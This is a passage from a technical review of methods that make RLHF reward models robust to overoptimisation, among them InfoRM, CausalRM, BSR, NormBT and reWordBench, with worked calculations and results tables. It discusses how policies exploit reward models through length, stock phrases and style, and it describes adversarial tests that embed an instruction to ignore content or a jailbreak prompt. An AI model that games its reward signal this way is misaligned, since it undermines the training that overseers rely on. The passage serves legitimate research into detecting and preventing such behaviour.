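The first part is the Bradley–Terry loss. KL_c and KL_r measure how far the latent distributions of the chosen and rejected responses are from a standard normal distribution, which is the same for every text.

For a single dimension, the KL term is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), measured in nats. A fair coin flip carries 0.69 nats. The term is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, but the dimension then contains only noise. Shifting the mean to 1 raises the term to 0.5 nats, which adds 0.05 to the loss when β is 0.1, and shifting it to 2 raises the term to 2 nats. Reducing σ to 0.5 makes the dimension more precise and adds another 0.32 nats. Training keeps a feature only if it lowers the preference loss by more than β times the KL it adds.

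### How well InfoRM works

The simulations follow the gold reward model design. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of responses to 20,000 prompts, and proxies of 70 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters learned from the labels. The researchers then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against each proxy with PPO. In one version of the data, they swapped 25% of the labels.

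With an ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter proxy, the gold score eventually fell while the proxy score kept rising, and the noisy labels made the decline much worse. With InfoRM, both scores rose throughout, with or without the noise. The final gold score was also higher with InfoRM than with a larger ordinary proxy. When the PPO prompts came from a different dataset, the ordinary proxy's results got much worse, while InfoRM's stayed fairly stable.

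As in the GRM experiments, randomly swapped labels are an easier test than consistent human errors. A bottleneck handles random swaps particularly well, because a model can fit them only by memorising details of individual pairs, and storing each detail uses nats but helps predict very few labels.

Miao and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter models on Anthropic's human preference data and had GPT-4 compare the resulting policies. On helpfulness prompts, the InfoRM policy won 49.0% of comparisons and lost 19.5% against a policy trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty. On the same prompts, it won 41.1% and lost 25.5% against a policy trained with a weight-averaged reward model. Those two policies were about even on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions from other sources, where InfoRM won 30.3% and lost 29.2%. The InfoRM policies also wrote shorter responses than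 policies trained with the ordinary reward model, as expected if the InfoRM reward model relied less on length.

Accuracy on fixed tests changed less. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary and InfoRM reward models on four backbones. InfoRM gained 1.2 to 3.8 points on RewardBench and 0.4 to 1.2 points on RM-Bench, while in-distribution accuracy mostly changed by no more than half a point. The paper gives only the overall average for RM-Bench, which could hide a real improvement, because a model that stopped favouring elaborate answers would gain on the hard comparisons and lose on the easy ones.

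### Detecting overoptimisation from outliers

InfoRM's latent space may also help developers notice when a policy has begun to exploit its reward model. The 2024 paper compares the latent vectors of responses written before and after reinforcement learning. GPT-4 marked responses as overoptimised if they were too cautious, missed the user's intent or were repetitive. Most of the marked responses lay far from the starting policy's responses in the latent space.

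The Cluster Separation Index (CSI) quantifies this observation. A clustering algorithm groups the trained policy's responses by their latent vectors. The developer multiplies the number of responses in each cluster by the distance from the cluster's centre to the nearest response by the starting policy, then adds up the results. If 90 responses form a cluster 0.2 away from the nearest starting response and 10 form another cluster 5 away, CSI is 90 × 0.2 + 10 × 5 = 68, of which the distant cluster contributes 50.

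In one run against an ordinary reward model, CSI jumped between steps 600 and 700, as outliers appeared. Miao and colleagues propose stopping training when a change in CSI is more than ten times the average of its earlier changes. This works even if the policy isn't trained on InfoRM's scores, but the developer must run the policy's responses through an InfoRM model to get the latent vectors.

CSI does not work with an ordinary reward model's hidden states, which are more widely dispersed because the Bradley–Terry loss does not keep unneeded variation out. A response can therefore be an outlier for harmless reasons, such as an unusual topic, and the researchers show groups of outliers that GPT-4 did not mark as overoptimised. Even in InfoRM's latent space, distance measures only how much a response differs from the starting policy's responses, so it might also grow if a policy learned to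 write much better answers.

### From Euclidean to Mahalanobis distance

The 2025 paper replaces the ordinary Euclidean distance in CSI with the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how much the starting policy's responses vary in each direction:

D = √( (s − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (s − m) )

where m is the mean of the starting policy's latent vectors and C their covariance matrix. Suppose these vectors have a spread of 2 in one dimension and 0.1 in another, with no correlation between the two. A response that lies 1 unit from the mean has a Euclidean distance of 1 in either case. Its Mahalanobis distance is 0.5 if it lies along the first dimension and 10 if it lies along the second, where a shift of that size is very unusual.

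In a test with a Llama 2 model, Mahalanobis distance separated overoptimised responses from the rest, but the groups overlapped heavily under Euclidean distance. This weakens the case for the original CSI, which uses Euclidean distance, although CSI measures distance to the nearest response rather than the mean.

The new distance can be used to calculate a more interpretable warning sign, the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP). If the starting policy's latent vectors are normally distributed, we can calculate the probability that one of them would lie as far out as a given response. MOP is the share of the trained policy's responses for which this probability is below 1%. It stayed low early in training and rose sharply when outliers appeared. The researchers drop extreme responses from the starting set to make its distribution closer to normal, so the 1% is only approximate.

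They also subtract a multiple of D from the reward during PPO. This serves the same purpose as a KL penalty but lets the policy change its wording as long as the latent vectors stay in a familiar region. The table compares policies trained with InfoRM against those trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty, on Anthropic's harmlessness prompts. Each cell gives the percentages of comparisons won and lost, as judged by GPT-4.

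| Language model | InfoRM alone | InfoRM with the distance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.9 / 28.4 | 42.8 / 16.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.6 / 32.9 | 45.2 / 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.7 / 37.8 | 33.9 / 27.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.1 / 27.3 | 42.1 / 18.8 |

InfoRM alone won easily with all four models on helpfulness prompts, but it lost with two of them on harmlessness prompts, where Miao and colleagues acknowledge that some overoptimisation remained. The policy therefore still needed to be restrained despite the bottleneck in the reward model, and the better results are partly due to the distance penalty.

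### CausalRM: separating two kinds of feature

InfoRM has one latent vector and discards the information that vector doesn't hold. CausalRM, the method in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, has two latent vectors. The "causal" one, with 128 dimensions, is meant to hold what determines human preference, and the "non-causal" one, with 512, everything else, including length and style. Both are Gaussian, as in InfoRM, and the linear reward head receives only the causal one.

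Nothing so far forces the encoder to store information in the non-causal vector. A second part of the model therefore reconstructs the backbone's hidden state from both vectors, and training penalises the squared error. The error is small only if the two vectors together retain most of the information in the hidden state.

The last component is an adversary, a small linear head that tries to predict the preference label from the non-causal vector. Between the adversary and the encoder sits a gradient reversal layer. It passes values forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −1 on the way back. The same training step therefore makes the adversary better at predicting the label and changes the encoder so that the prediction gets harder. The encoder's loss is

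preference loss + 0.001 · (KL of both vectors) + 0.001 · reconstruction error − 0.05 · adversary's loss

The researchers trained CausalRM and three other reward models on the same data, using 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. For maths, they used the solution pairs that Nath and colleagues built for their goal-conditioned method, and for dialogue, they used Anthropic's preference data. The table shows average pairwise accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar tests. The last column shows the share of unfamiliar maths problems that a policy solved after PPO, compared with 80.0% before PPO.

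| Reward model | Maths, familiar | Maths, unfamiliar | Dialogue, familiar | Dialogue, unfamiliar | Policy, unfamiliar maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 83.0 | 70.6 | 59.7 | 83.1 |
| Goal-conditioned | 68.3 | 82.2 | 71.1 | 60.7 | 88.5 |
| InfoRM | 66.1 | 82.5 | 70.8 | 59.8 | 49.9 |
| CausalRM | 70.1 | 85.6 | 72.3 | 62.3 | 89.6 |

CausalRM had the best average in every column, and its lead in accuracy was larger than the variation between three training runs. The lead varied by test set. On TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, CausalRM scored 66.2%, compared with 58.5% for the ordinary model, but on the MATH competition problems the ordinary model did better, with 60.2% to CausalRM's 58.4%.

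In this comparison, InfoRM was no better than an ordinary reward model on fixed tests, and it ruined the maths policy, which increasingly wrote truncated solutions without the required final answer as PPO went on. The bottleneck setting may be partly responsible. InfoRM was trained with a KL weight of 0.1, the value its developers recommend, but they chose that value on a dialogue dataset. CausalRM's KL weights were a hundred times smaller. A strong bottleneck could remove the details that distinguish a complete solution from an incomplete one. The comparison therefore shows that InfoRM needs tuning for each task, but it does not rule out InfoRM working on maths.

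### Tests with length, a stock phrase and edited answers

To test sensitivity to length, the researchers grouped correct maths solutions by length and compared the average reward of each group. A reward model that judges only correctness should give every group about the same average. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for CausalRM. The other reward models' scores varied much more and mostly fell as solutions got longer.

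The flattery test used the opening "Sure, here is the response:", which is closer to a stock phrase than to flattery. The researchers added it to 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. In the test data they added it to 30% of each group, so it no longer indicated the better response. The table gives accuracy on the altered tests and, in brackets, the change from the same type of model trained on clean data.

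| Reward model | Familiar dialogue | Unfamiliar dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.2 (−11.4) | 53.9 (−5.8) |
| Goal-conditioned | 62.2 (−8.9) | 56.9 (−3.8) |
| InfoRM | 66.8 (−4.0) | 57.3 (−2.5) |
| CausalRM | 70.6 (−1.7) | 61.2 (−1.1) |

Both bottleneck methods were less affected by the phrase than the other two. This is the clearest evidence for InfoRM from a group promoting a rival method.

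A reward model could pass these tests by being insensitive to everything, so the researchers also edited only the final answers of maths solutions. When they replaced a right answer with a wrong one, CausalRM lowered the solution's score in 86.1% of cases, the goal-conditioned model in 70.1%, the ordinary model in 65.0% and InfoRM in 29.1%. The results were nearly the same when they corrected a wrong answer. CausalRM is therefore less sensitive to length and more sensitive to correctness than the ordinary model.

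CausalRM's accuracy on unfamiliar maths fell by 2.5 points when the reconstruction term was removed, by 4.1 without the adversary, and by 11.0 without either KL term. Without the adversary, CausalRM scored 81.5%, below the ordinary model's 83.0%, so splitting the latent vector is not enough by itself.

In another comparison, a version with a single latent vector lost 3.1 points on unfamiliar maths, which the researchers attribute to the missing split. But its results match the InfoRM baseline's on every test set, so it is probably the same model, with a KL weight of 0.1. If so, the comparison changes both the strength of the bottleneck and the number of latent vectors, and either could explain the loss.

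### What a bottleneck keeps

InfoRM and CausalRM use only preference labels to learn which features to discard. If a spurious feature predicts the labels, nothing in training pushes a bottleneck to remove it.

Even with a penalty on the information it encodes, a reward model can learn an irrelevant feature that only moderately predicts preferences. Suppose that in 80% of pairs the chosen response contains a stock phrase and the rejected one doesn't, and that in the other 20% the reverse is true. The encoder can record the phrase by setting one latent mean to +0.5 when it is present and −0.5 when it is absent. This uses 0.125 nats per response, or 0.25 per pair, which adds 0.025 to the loss at β = 0.1. A linear head can then use the phrase to lower the preference loss from 0.69 to about 0.63. This reduction of 0.06 is more than twice the added penalty, so training keeps the phrase in the representation.

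More generally, let p be the share of pairs in which the feature points to the chosen response. For small shifts, and if nothing else in the latent vector already predicts the labels, recording the feature pays off whenever

(2p − 1)² > β

The threshold is p = 66% at β = 0.1 and 52% at β = 0.001. The same threshold applies to aspects of quality, so raising β far enough to exclude a strong spurious feature would also exclude every aspect of quality that predicts the labels less well.

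CausalRM's adversary does not solve this problem and could make it worse. It pushes information that predicts the label out of the non-causal vector. If length predicts the label, the adversary pushes length out too, and the reconstruction term then favours storing it in the causal vector, where the reward head can use it. The training loss separates features by whether they predict the label, not by whether they cause people to prefer a response.

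The CausalRM paper proves that the causal features can be recovered, up to an invertible transformation. The proof assumes that the data come from several environments that differ only in their spurious features. For example, longer answers might tend to win in one dataset and shorter ones in another. The proof also assumes that the learned representation has the same distribution in every environment. CausalRM's loss has no term that compares environments, so training does not enforce this second assumption.

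CausalRM nevertheless did much better on the phrase test than this argument implies. The phrase was about as informative as the one in the calculation, and CausalRM's KL weight was so low that recording the phrase would have added almost nothing to the training loss. Neither the theorem nor the ablations explain why the model relied on the phrase so little. Training a small probe to predict the phrase from the causal vector would show whether the encoder removed it or the reward head gave it little weight.

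### Naming the unwanted feature in advance

Developers can supply the missing information by stating which feature the reward model should ignore. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, did this for length. They trained two linear heads on the same hidden state, one for quality and one for length, and applied the Bradley–Terry loss to the sum of their scores. An added loss shapes what each head learns:

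length loss = |corr(quality score, length)| − corr(length score, length)

The correlations come from each training batch. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score has a correlation of 1 with length. After training, the developer discards the length head and uses only the quality score for reinforcement learning.

AI judges are biased towards long answers, so Chen and colleagues compared policies at equal response lengths. Policies trained with ODIN did better than those trained with an ordinary reward model, under both PPO and a simpler algorithm. They still did better when the researchers tuned the ordinary model's policies more, including with a direct penalty on length. A stronger KL penalty also kept responses short, but it held the policy close to its starting point and lowered its win rate.

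A score can have zero correlation with length and still depend on it, for example if it rises with length up to a point and then falls. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use a stricter condition in *Beyond Reward Hacking*. They divide responses into groups, for example by length, and penalise the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between groups. MMD measures the distance between entire distributions, and with suitable settings it is zero only when the distributions are identical. The penalty also works for other features, such as whether a response begins with a certain phrase.

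The CausalRM researchers ran both methods on their own data, telling each one which feature to ignore. The table gives average pairwise accuracy.

| Method | Maths, familiar | Maths, unfamiliar | Phrase test, familiar | Phrase test, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 68.8 | 83.2 | 66.7 | 57.5 |
| MMD penalty | 69.3 | 83.6 | 67.1 | 57.9 |
| CausalRM | 70.1 | 85.6 | 70.6 | 61.2 |

CausalRM's scores also varied least across lengths, with a standard deviation of 0.03 compared with 0.09 for the MMD penalty and 0.12 for ODIN. An independent replication would be particularly useful because the methods with more information surprisingly did worse, and a group with its own method to promote ran all three.

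In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) also name the unwanted feature but remove it before any preference training. Their method, CARD, trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses text into latent variables and reconstructs the text from them. One group of these variables must be statistically independent of the named feature, and the reward model learns only from that group.

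The test of CARD used shoe reviews. In the training data, positive reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. The test sets gradually weakened this link and then reversed it. In the worst case, an ordinary reward model scored 31%, one with the MMD penalty 34% and CARD 60%. Guessing would give about 50%. However, a reward model trained on all of the autoencoder's variables, including the spurious ones, scored 55%. Most of the improvement in worst-case accuracy therefore came from the autoencoder's representation, and removing the spurious variables added only 5 points. The models were small and old (BERT and GPT-2), so the result may not hold for current reward models.

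Every method of this kind can remove too much. If thorough answers tend to be longer, making the score independent of length also removes part of the credit for thoroughness. The theory that supports CARD defines the variables worth keeping as those independent of the named feature, so thoroughness would count as spurious.

### Information from annotators and edited responses

Developers can't name every feature that a policy might exploit. Chen and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work showing that a model cannot separate underlying factors without either supervision or built-in assumptions about the model and the data. Ng and colleagues examine whether differences between annotators could provide that supervision.

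Suppose one annotator values accuracy, clarity and length, and another values accuracy, clarity and flattery, so the features they share are accuracy and clarity. Ng and colleagues prove that a model can recover the shared features if, among other conditions, each annotator's reward is a linear function of the underlying features and annotators vary enough in how they weigh them. The shared features are the genuine ones only if every annotator cares about all the genuine features and no spurious feature influences every annotator. If every annotator favours long answers, for example, length is a spurious feature that Ng and colleagues call "indistinguishable from a true causal one".

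That last condition is hard to meet for length. The approach also requires data that records which annotator gave each label. Ng and colleagues tested only the version of their method in which the developer names the unwanted feature.

Reward models can also be trained on edited responses. CROME (Srivastava et al., 2025) uses a language model to list the qualities that matter for a prompt, such as factual accuracy, and to rewrite responses so that one of these qualities is better or worse. The original and the rewrite form a new preference pair. Other pairs differ mainly in irrelevant ways, and the reward model learns to score both responses equally. In the example at the start of this section, a few pairs of equally long answers that differ only in accuracy would rule out the length rule. The developer does not have to list the spurious features, but the language model's judgments of quality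 replace the missing labels, and any bias in them enters the training data.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (2025) splits a reward into a part that depends only on the response and a part that depends on how the response fits the prompt, then uses the first part to decide which training pairs to prioritise. Irrelevant features such as length and stock phrases look the same whatever the prompt, so they belong mostly to the first part. Flattery is an exception, because whether a response agrees with the user depends on what the user wrote. Some genuine qualities, such as correct grammar, also have little to do with the prompt, so the split only partly separates relevant features from irrelevant ones.

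## Does penalising extreme scores and sensitivity to rewording help?

InfoRM and CausalRM restrict the information that reaches the reward head. Developers can also constrain the scores themselves. In 2025, researchers proposed two ways to do this, each of which adds one term to the training loss. One term penalises extreme scores, and the other penalises large differences between the scores of a response and its paraphrase.

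### Where extreme scores come from

With a linear head, a score is the product of two vector lengths and the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

r = u·h = ‖u‖ · ‖h‖ · cos ψ

If ‖u‖ is 1 and the cosine is 0.05, a hidden state of length 100 scores 5 and one of length 200 scores 10. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main source of overoptimisation is hidden state norm dispersion, meaning that the lengths, or norms, of the hidden states become too widely spread.

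They use "overoptimisation" to mean what most researchers would call overfitting, where a reward model's accuracy rises on familiar data but stalls or falls on unfamiliar data.

Their argument begins with the Bradley–Terry loss, which keeps falling as the gap between two scores widens. The gap is

r_c − r_r = ‖u‖ · ‖h_c − h_r‖ · cos ψ′

where ψ′ is the angle between u and the difference of the two hidden states. In their experiments ‖u‖ stayed within about 2% of its starting value of 1, so the backbone had to widen the gap, either by moving the hidden states apart or by lining up their difference with u. In two 3-billion-parameter models, the average distance between the hidden states in a pair grew throughout training, and it varied more and more from pair to pair.

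### Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation

Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR), adds a penalty to the preference loss:

total loss = preference loss + λ · (mean score of all responses in the batch)²

Suppose a batch has two pairs, with scores of 10 and −10 in the first and 6 and −2 in the second. The mean is 1, so the penalty is 1, and with λ = 0.001 it adds 0.001 to the loss. The extreme scores of 10 and −10 cancel out in the mean. The penalty pushes all four scores down by the same amount, so it doesn't directly change the gap within either pair.

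Hong and colleagues also give a gradient for BSR, but it is the gradient of a different penalty, the mean of the squared scores, which here would be (100 + 100 + 36 + 4)/4 = 60. This penalty pulls each score towards zero in proportion to its size, so it acts most strongly on 10 and −10. Their explanation of why BSR works requires the squared penalty, but the paper does not reconcile the two versions.

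### Accuracy on new prompts and new responses

The researchers used ArmoRM as the gold reward model to label 51,200 pairs of responses from 17 language models. They then tested on new prompts, on responses from four other language models, and on both at once. They report the results as Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that equals twice the share of correctly ordered pairs, minus 1. The table shows the results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama backbone, converted to pairwise accuracy.

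| Training loss | Familiar | New prompts | New responses | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.8 | 84.0 | 81.0 | 80.5 |
| BSR | 84.9 | 85.1 | 82.0 | 81.5 |
| Hinge (no reward for gaps beyond a limit) | 84.6 | 84.1 | 81.1 | 80.5 |
| Extra push towards wide gaps | 83.8 | 83.2 | 79.6 | 79.2 |
| Gap divided by the size of the two scores | 81.6 | 81.4 | 77.7 | 77.5 |

BSR gained about 1 point on each unfamiliar set and almost nothing on familiar data. The gains were similar with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen backbone, smaller with a 1-billion-parameter Llama, and close to zero with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen.

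The source of the responses mattered much more than the choice of loss. The ordinary 3-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly ranked 85.0% of familiar pairs and 85.3% of pairs with new prompts, but only 79.6% of pairs with new responses. Some of that drop may come from harder pairs, since the four new language models were all small and their answers may have been closer in quality than those of the 17 original models, which ranged from weak early ones to GPT-4.

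### Does the spread cause the problem?

The best evidence for a causal link is that the loss encouraging wider gaps did worse than the ordinary loss on every test, while BSR made the lengths more uniform and mostly improved accuracy. But both losses change the scores as well as the lengths, so either change could explain the results.

The lengths of the hidden states also vary too little to produce extreme scores. In the published plots, they range from about 174 to 186 for the Qwen model and from 90.75 to 92.75 for the Llama model, probably because both families rescale hidden states in their final step. At a length of 92, a score of 5 requires a cosine of 0.054. Making that hidden state 2% longer would raise the score to 5.1, whereas turning it 1 degree towards u would raise it to 6.6. Unless individual responses vary much more than the plots show, extreme scores come almost entirely from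 the direction of the hidden states.

A more direct test is to equalise the lengths of the hidden states and see whether accuracy improves. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, placed LayerNorm, which rescales hidden states to nearly the same length, before the reward head of a Gemma 2B model. Average RewardBench accuracy was 72.25% both with and without it. The test covered only one backbone and one fixed benchmark, but accuracy should have improved if uneven lengths were the main problem.

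Dividing the gap by √(r_c² + r_r²), as in the last row of the accuracy table, caps it at √2, so the model can never assign a probability above about 80% to the chosen response, however clear the choice. This cap could hurt accuracy whatever the role of length, which makes the row less informative than it looks. The evidence therefore shows that spread accompanies poor generalisation in these models, but doesn't establish that spread causes it.

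Xie and colleagues also tested BSR on the Gemma model, with 80,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. The RewardBench average was 72.23%, compared with 72.25% for the ordinary model. Safety rose by about 1 point and reasoning fell by about 1 point. Xie and colleagues were promoting a rival method. Small models like this one also gained little from BSR in the original experiments, so the result is a failure to replicate only in the setting where BSR is weakest.

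### Less reliance on style

Hong and colleagues also trained 8-billion-parameter Llama models with BSR on 80,000 Skywork pairs and tested them on RM-Bench. The wrong answer has the more elaborate style in this benchmark's "hard" comparisons and the plainer style in its "easy" ones.

| λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
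| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

The paper's headline gain of more than 5% is on the hard comparisons. Overall accuracy did not change, because the models lost about as much on easy comparisons as they gained on hard ones. A stronger penalty made the models rely less on style, but it did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the styles matched. The ordinary model is Skywork's published one and was not retrained to match the BSR models' setup, but the trend across the three BSR models does not depend on it.

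A penalty that shrank every score by the same factor would leave all rankings unchanged, so BSR must alter the representation in some other way. The researchers measured the effective rank of the hidden states, which is roughly the number of directions they use (20 if they spread evenly over 20 directions). For the ordinary model it was 23 on the training data and 34 on RM-Bench, and for the BSR model it was 33 to 34 on both. The researchers conclude that the ordinary model had overfitted to its training data. However, effective rank hardly differs between the two models on the unfamiliar text in RM-Bench, so it does not explain why they rank that text differently.

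The policies showed a similar change in style. With 8-billion-parameter reward models, the average AlpacaEval 2 response was 2,180 characters long after training with the ordinary model and 1,337 after training with BSR. The length-adjusted win rate was 8.41% with the ordinary model and 9.02% with BSR, which the paper describes as a 7% increase (in relative terms). A difference of 0.6 points on about 800 prompts is inconclusive, but producing equally good answers with 39% less text is a real improvement. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the gold score of the policy trained against the ordinary model stalled in the second half of training, while that of the policy trained against the BSR model kept rising.

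### Pairs that are close together

Xie and colleagues propose a different problem with the distance between hidden states. The size of the update that a pair gives the reward head is

(probability given to the wrong ranking) × ‖h_c − h_r‖

Suppose a reward model gives the preferred response a 50% chance of being better in each of two pairs, and the responses' hidden states are 1 apart in the first pair and 10 apart in the second. The updates have sizes of 0.5 and 5, although the model is equally wrong about both pairs. The first pair might be two programs that differ by one bug, and the second a refusal and a harmful answer. On RewardBench, reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the weakest updates.

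Their method, NormBT, weights each pair's loss by the average distance in recent batches divided by the pair's own distance. If the average is 5, the weights in the example are 5 and 0.5, and both updates become 2.5. Across two backbones and two training sets, NormBT raised the RewardBench average by 1.2 to 1.7 points. For Gemma 2B trained on Unified-Feedback, reasoning accuracy rose from 75.4% to 80.7%. NormBT also gave higher gold scores in best-of-n with up to 402 samples.

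A small distance can also mean that two responses are equally good or that the label is wrong, and NormBT gives those pairs more weight too. The researchers assume carefully checked data. The method also depends heavily on its running average. Removing it lowered the average RewardBench score to 67.8%, well below the score with the ordinary loss.

Limiting confidence does not always help either. Label smoothing lowered the same average from 72.3% to 70.0%. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) builds the score from a sparse set of non-negative features and estimates the score's uncertainty. This cut the correlation between length and reward on RM-Bench's hard comparisons from 0.49 to 0.12, and kept scores closer to a gold model's under best-of-n. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes overoptimisation of implicit rewards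 to a lack of normalisation, but its analysis does not cover online training, in which the policy keeps generating new responses.

### reWordBench: the same pairs in different words

The second condition concerns wording. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, applied 28 transformations to RewardBench pairs and checked whether reward models still preferred the chosen response. Only some of the transformations strictly preserve meaning:

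- Additions such as quotation marks or extra spaces around punctuation leave the content intact. So does replacing letters with identical-looking ones from other alphabets, at least for a human reader.
- Automatic paraphrases, translation into Spanish and back, and conversion to speech and back usually preserve meaning but sometimes don't. In one example, "sharks" came back from speech as "sharps".
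- Other changes preserve only the correct ranking. Wrapping a harmful request in a jailbreak prompt changes the request, but a refusal should still win.

The table shows pairwise accuracy before and after seven of the changes. The first model is one of Yang and colleagues' GRMs, and the last is a generative model.

| Change | GRM 3B | Skywork 8B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side | 92 → 92 | 91 → 92 | 95 → 95 |
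| A letter deleted from 30% of words | 90 → 86 | 91 → 88 | 92 → 90 |
| Paraphrase | 90 → 76 | 91 → 75 | 92 → 82 |
| Chosen response added above the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 92 → 64 | 91 → 82 | 95 → 81 |
| Maths answer formats swapped | 93 → 80 | 95 → 73 | 97 → 83 |
| The other program added after the end of each program | 96 → 47 | 93 → 15 | 99 → 49 |
| "Bad" comments in right code, "good" in wrong code | 96 → 10 | 93 → 22 | 99 → 42 |

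The swapped formats expose a shortcut in RewardBench's maths pairs. The chosen solution always puts the answer in a box and the rejected one under a heading, so a model can score well by recognising the box. The programming changes are adversarial, but neither affects what the code does.

The paraphrase result is harder to interpret because Llama 3 70B, which rewrote both responses, may have corrected a flaw in the rejected one or introduced a flaw into the chosen one. A changed ranking would then be correct. Wu and colleagues checked only a small number of the rewrites by hand. GRM's accuracy fell about as much as the Skywork model's, so its text-generation loss gave no obvious protection against rewording.

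### Penalising sensitivity to paraphrase

To reduce this sensitivity, Wu and colleagues paraphrased each training response and added a penalty on the difference between the two scores:

loss = (score − human rating)² + α · (score − score of the paraphrase)²

They used ratings from HelpSteer2, a dataset of general conversations, instead of preference pairs, and set α to 10. If the rating is 3 and the model scores the response 3.2 and its paraphrase 2.6, the first term is 0.2² = 0.04 and the second is 10 × 0.6² = 3.6. The model could make the second term zero by giving every response the same score, so a strong penalty can reduce accuracy.

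With a linear head, the scores differ by u·(h − h′), where h′ is the paraphrase's hidden state. The backbone can therefore still encode wording under this penalty, as long as it does so in directions orthogonal to u.

The table compares an ordinary model with the penalised one on the original pairs and on all the transformed pairs. The last column gives the drop in accuracy on transformations other than paraphrase, none of which the model saw in training.

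| RewardBench subset | Original | Transformed | Drop, unseen transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 90.5 | 78.3 → 82.6 | 15.9 → 8.3 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 66.4 | 54.1 → 57.7 | 17.1 → 8.9 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 78.9 | 75.3 → 73.1 | 9.1 → 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 84.9 | 65.9 → 69.1 | 21.9 → 16.6 |

The penalty clearly helped with other kinds of change too. Adding the paraphrases as extra training data with the same ratings also helped, but less. Yet with the penalty, the drop on paraphrases themselves barely changed on Chat Hard (6.6 to 6.4 points) and rose slightly on Reasoning. The penalty may make scores less sensitive to small changes in general, without teaching the model which texts mean the same thing.

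A smaller drop in accuracy is not always an improvement, because it can come from lower accuracy on the original pairs. This accounted for more than half of the reduction on Chat Hard, where the penalty roughly halved the overall drop. On Safety, the penalised model was less accurate on both original and transformed pairs. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because HelpSteer2 has no explicit safety examples, but they note that it has no explicit maths or programming examples either, and accuracy on transformed reasoning pairs still rose.

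Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on whether accuracy on the original pairs or the transformed pairs better predicts performance in use. A reward model can do well on the original pairs by using shortcuts such as the boxed answer, while the transformed pairs include ciphers and misleading comments that few policies would produce. The researchers therefore also used both reward models to choose the best of 64 responses, with Llama 3 70B as the judge. The penalised model's choices won in up to 59% of cases. When the researchers kept only responses of nearly equal length, its choices won 58% of comparisons on RewardBench prompts and 57% on UltraFeedback prompts. A policy fine-tuned on its choices won 52%. Each figure comes from only 100 to 250 comparisons, so the 52% is indistinguishable from a tie. The judge also wrote the training paraphrases, so a reward model trained to score those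 paraphrases like the originals may have learned to favour the judge's style.

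## Do learned representations help reward models for robots and simulated agents?

A robot's reward model scores a trajectory, the sequence of states or camera images from one attempt at a task. Labelled trajectories are scarcer than labelled text. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) had about 45,000 scored trajectories for training, while the second-generation Skywork models learned from up to 40 million preference pairs. In simulated tasks, researchers often know the true reward, such as the distance between a robot's hand and its target, so they can measure a learned reward's error directly.

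### EPIC distance

Two reward functions can look different but have the same best policy. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change the best policy, and neither does shaping, which adds reward when an agent enters a promising state and subtracts it when the agent leaves. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) introduced Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which ignores such differences and compares reward functions without training a policy.

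EPIC begins by converting each reward function r to a standard form that removes shaping. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) gives it as

C(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[ γ r(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γ r(S, A, S′) ]

Here the agent takes action a in state s and reaches s′, γ is the discount on future reward, and E is the average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. With ρ for the Pearson correlation between the two converted rewards,

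EPIC distance = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 )

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite rewards. If both rewards depend only on the state reached, the conversion just subtracts a constant, so ρ is the ordinary correlation between them.

Gleave and colleagues prove that EPIC distance bounds how much true reward an agent can lose by optimising the learned reward instead. In their experiments, the distance also predicted policies' returns in unseen environments. But it depends on which states the researchers sample, as *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out. A learned reward can be close to the true one on familiar states and far from it elsewhere.

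### High preference accuracy, poor behaviour

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained small reward networks, with no pretraining, on 52,326 preference pairs for each of three simulated robot tasks. The labels came from the true reward. The table gives accuracy on new pairs and the success rate of policies trained on each reward, both in per cent.

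| Task | Preference accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
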